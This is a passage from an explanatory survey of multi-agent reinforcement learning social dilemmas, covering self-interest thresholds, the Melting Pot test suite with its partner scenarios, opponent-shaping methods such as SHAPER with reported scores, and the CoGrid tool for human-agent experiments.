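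The same calculation works for the dilemma coin game with the payoffs from the 2017 tournament. Against a greedy partner, restraint is better if −56s + 109(1 − s) is more than 2, so s must be below about 0.65. Against a restrained partner, the limit is about 0.75. The level is the lower of these limits, about 0.65.

For larger games, Willis and colleagues had to estimate the level by training agents. They started with one agent and added others until the game was full, which often produced selfish behaviour. They then lowered s in stages and looked for the point where the group's total reward recovered. They used Melting Pot's seven-player versions of Harvest and Cleanup, called Commons Harvest and Clean Up.

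In Commons Harvest, groups of two to four agents preserved the apples, but groups of five to seven depleted them. Each agent in a larger group bears a smaller part of the damage it does. With seven agents, the total reward was 295 when each kept 33% of its own reward and 540 when each kept 29%. In Clean Up, one agent eventually only cleaned and picked no apples, so its reward came from its share of what the others picked.

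Levels from games with different numbers of players are hard to compare directly, because the rest of the reward is split among more players. It is clearer to ask how many points for another player must be worth as much to an agent as one point of its own:

| Game | Players | Self-interest level | Weight on own reward relative to one other player's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma coin game, from the 2017 payoffs | 2 | 0.65 | 1.8 to 1 |
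| Clean Up | 7 | 0.25 to 0.29 | 2 to 1, or up to 2.5 to 1 |
| Commons Harvest | 7 | 0.29 to 0.33 | 2.5 to 1, or up to 3 to 1 |

By this measure, the small coin game is about as strong a dilemma as the two larger worlds, though its figure comes from two fixed policies and theirs come from training. The difference between Clean Up and Commons Harvest is also uncertain. Willis and colleagues rejected a level of 0.29 for Clean Up because total reward at that level was lower than the best total (p = 0.06, with a threshold of 0.1). At the more common threshold of 0.05, both games would have the same estimate.

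A third game, Externality Mushrooms, turned out not to be a social dilemma by their definition. Players can eat red mushrooms, which reward only the eater, or green ones, which reward everyone. Eating either kind makes more of it grow. Agents trained from scratch ate almost only red mushrooms, though even a selfish agent would have earned more from green ones, because other players would later eat the new green mushrooms and share the reward. The agents had failed to learn a strategy whose rewards came late. A low score in a mixed-motive game can therefore result from a failure to learn rather than a conflict of interest.

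### Melting Pot and unfamiliar partners

In all these experiments, the agents mostly played with others from the same research project. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) introduced a standard test in which agents play with a "background population" of partners they have never met. Researchers can train their agents on the same map for as long as they like beforehand, but the agents can't update their policies during the test. The games have between two and sixteen players.

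The second version, by Agapiou and colleagues, has more than 50 maps and more than 250 test scenarios. In some scenarios, the tested agents are the majority and a few strangers join them. In others, a few tested agents join a group of strangers and may have to adapt to its habits. The main score is the average return of the tested agents.

For the dilemma coin game, the suite has seven scenarios with different partners, which call for different behaviour:

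| Partner | What it does | What earns the tested agent most |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | Takes only its own colour | Taking every coin |
| Defector | Takes every coin | Taking every coin |
| Generous reciprocator | Turns greedy for 150 steps if the agent takes three of its coins within 150 steps | Restraint |
| Harsh reciprocator | Turns greedy for 100 steps if the agent takes one of its coins | Restraint |
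| Two "strong" reciprocators | Go after the agent's coins first, to hurt it, and then turn greedy | Restraint |

In the remaining scenario, the partner is either a cooperator or a defector. A cooperator and a reciprocator behave identically until someone takes one of their coins, so an agent can tell them apart only by provoking them. A harsh reciprocator then retaliates for 100 steps.

An agent can also raise the main score by exploiting a cooperator. Agapiou and colleagues suggest measuring the strangers' returns as well, to see whether the tested agents harm them.

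They trained three standard learning methods for a billion steps each, along with versions that shared rewards within the group. None learned to cooperate in the coin game, although their published scores look good. The suite converts raw scores to a scale on which the worst agent gets 0 and the best gets 1. In the coin game, an agent that moves at random scores far below zero, because it keeps losing points to its partner. If a random agent scored −100, a greedy one 0 and the best one 50, the greedy agent would get 100/150 = 0.67 on this scale. (These numbers are invented.)

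In Clean Up, only the agents that shared rewards did significantly better than random agents, but across the suite they did worse than selfish agents. One reason may be that an agent with a shared reward is rewarded even when it does nothing.

Some scenarios test whether a newcomer can learn from the group it joins. In Allelopathic Harvest, sixteen players plant and eat berries of three colours. A player gets 2 points for eating a berry of its favourite colour and 1 for any other. Each colour ripens faster the more of it there is, so a field of one colour ripens three times as fast as an even mix. In one scenario, four players that prefer red join twelve that plant green. The newcomers do best by planting green too, because a green field gives them 1 point per berry at triple speed, while an even mix gives about 1.33 points per berry at normal speed.

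In another game, Boat Race, pairs of players row across a river eight times. One scenario places the tested agent with four players that row badly and one that rows well. The agent can try one partner after another, or it can watch the other boats during the first race and pick the good rower for the second. The agent's choice of partners could reveal which strategy it used, though its score doesn't. Trying partners in turn finds the good rower by the second race only 40% of the time, so an agent that nearly always has the right partner by then must have learned from watching.

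### Games "in the Matrix"

Melting Pot also includes a family of games that combine a grid world with a payoff table like that of the Prisoner's Dilemma. A round of "Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix" works like this:

1. Two players walk around a map and pick up two kinds of token, "cooperate" and "defect".
2. Each player sees its own collection but not the other's.
3. One player fires a beam at the other, which starts an interaction.
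4. Each player's share of cooperate tokens becomes its probability of cooperating.
5. Both players receive the average payoff that these probabilities would produce.
6. Both leave the map briefly, lose their tokens and start collecting again.

Suppose the first player has three cooperate tokens and one defect token, and the second has one and three. They cooperate with probabilities of 75% and 25%. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, the first player gets

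0.19 × 3 + 0.56 × 0 + 0.06 × 5 + 0.19 × 1 = 1.06

and the second gets 3.56. Cooperation is therefore a matter of degree, and each player commits to it gradually. An agent that sees its partner heading for defect tokens can still change its own collection before they meet, so it benefits from inferring what its partner is collecting, much as in the recipe game.

Khan and colleagues built a smaller version on an eight-by-eight grid to test SHAPER, their method for steering how a partner learns. The table gives average scores per episode with a naive learner as the partner:

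| Agent | Its score | Naive learner's score |
|---|---|---|
| SHAPER | 22.44 | 21.49 |
| Good Shepherd, without memory | 16.16 | 24.35 |
| M-FOS, trained with evolution strategies | 15.49 | 23.88 |
| Ordinary learner that had finished training | 6.33 | 6.96 |
| Another naive learner | 5.56 | 5.56 |

SHAPER and its partner each earned about four times as much as two naive learners did. SHAPER achieved this partly by collecting most of the tokens early on, especially the defect ones, which left its partner with cooperate tokens. The partner then earned some reward from cooperative play and learned to repeat it. By the end, about 60% of the partner's tokens and 40% of SHAPER's were cooperate tokens, compared with about 10% for two naive learners.

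Memory matters more here than in the coin game. Agents see only part of the grid, and Khan and colleagues changed the token positions from one episode to the next because they had found signs that agents could otherwise manage without memory. SHAPER scored about 6 points more than the memoryless Good Shepherd, whereas in the coin game it scored less. Still, the Good Shepherd did nearly three times as well as a naive learner, so the game doesn't strictly require memory. The methods differ more clearly in a version based on matching pennies, where SHAPER scored 0.14 points, M-FOS 0.11 and the Good Shepherd 0.

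The trained agents scored lower with some partners that were also trying to shape them. Two copies of SHAPER scored 16.48 each, and two copies of M-FOS scored 16.25. But SHAPER paired with M-FOS scored only 7.32 and 5.08, hardly more than two naive learners did. SHAPER and the Good Shepherd scored 28.61 and 20.23, while two Good Shepherds scored nothing. So two methods that each produce cooperation with a learner may fail to cooperate with each other.

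Language models can shape partners too, at least in simpler games. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted the idea behind SHAPER to a small language model and found that it could steer another model's learning in repeated two-action games. The agents chose each action with a single word, so they didn't have to carry out a plan over many steps as an agent on a grid does.

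### Faster experiments, and experiments with people

Khan and colleagues used their own smaller grid because Melting Pot doesn't run on graphics processors. Training one method on that grid still took about five days on a machine with eight graphics processors. The two versions of the game also differ, so their scores are not comparable. Melting Pot's version has a 23-by-15 map with walls and fixed token positions, and players start each round with one token of each kind, so they can never be purely cooperative or purely greedy.

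CoGrid, which McDonald and Gonzalez released in 2026, is meant to reduce such rebuilding. Researchers write a multi-agent grid game once in Python, and can then train agents on it using graphics processors and have people play it in a web browser. A companion tool, Multi-User Gymnasium, handles instructions, waiting rooms, player matching and data collection. Each participant's browser runs its own copy of the game and corrects it when another player's moves arrive late, so a slow connection doesn't spoil a fast game.

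This makes it easier to test agents with human partners. CoGrid is a tool for building new games and, unlike Melting Pot, isn't intended as a standard set of tests. Researchers who use it must still agree on rules and partners before they can compare scores.
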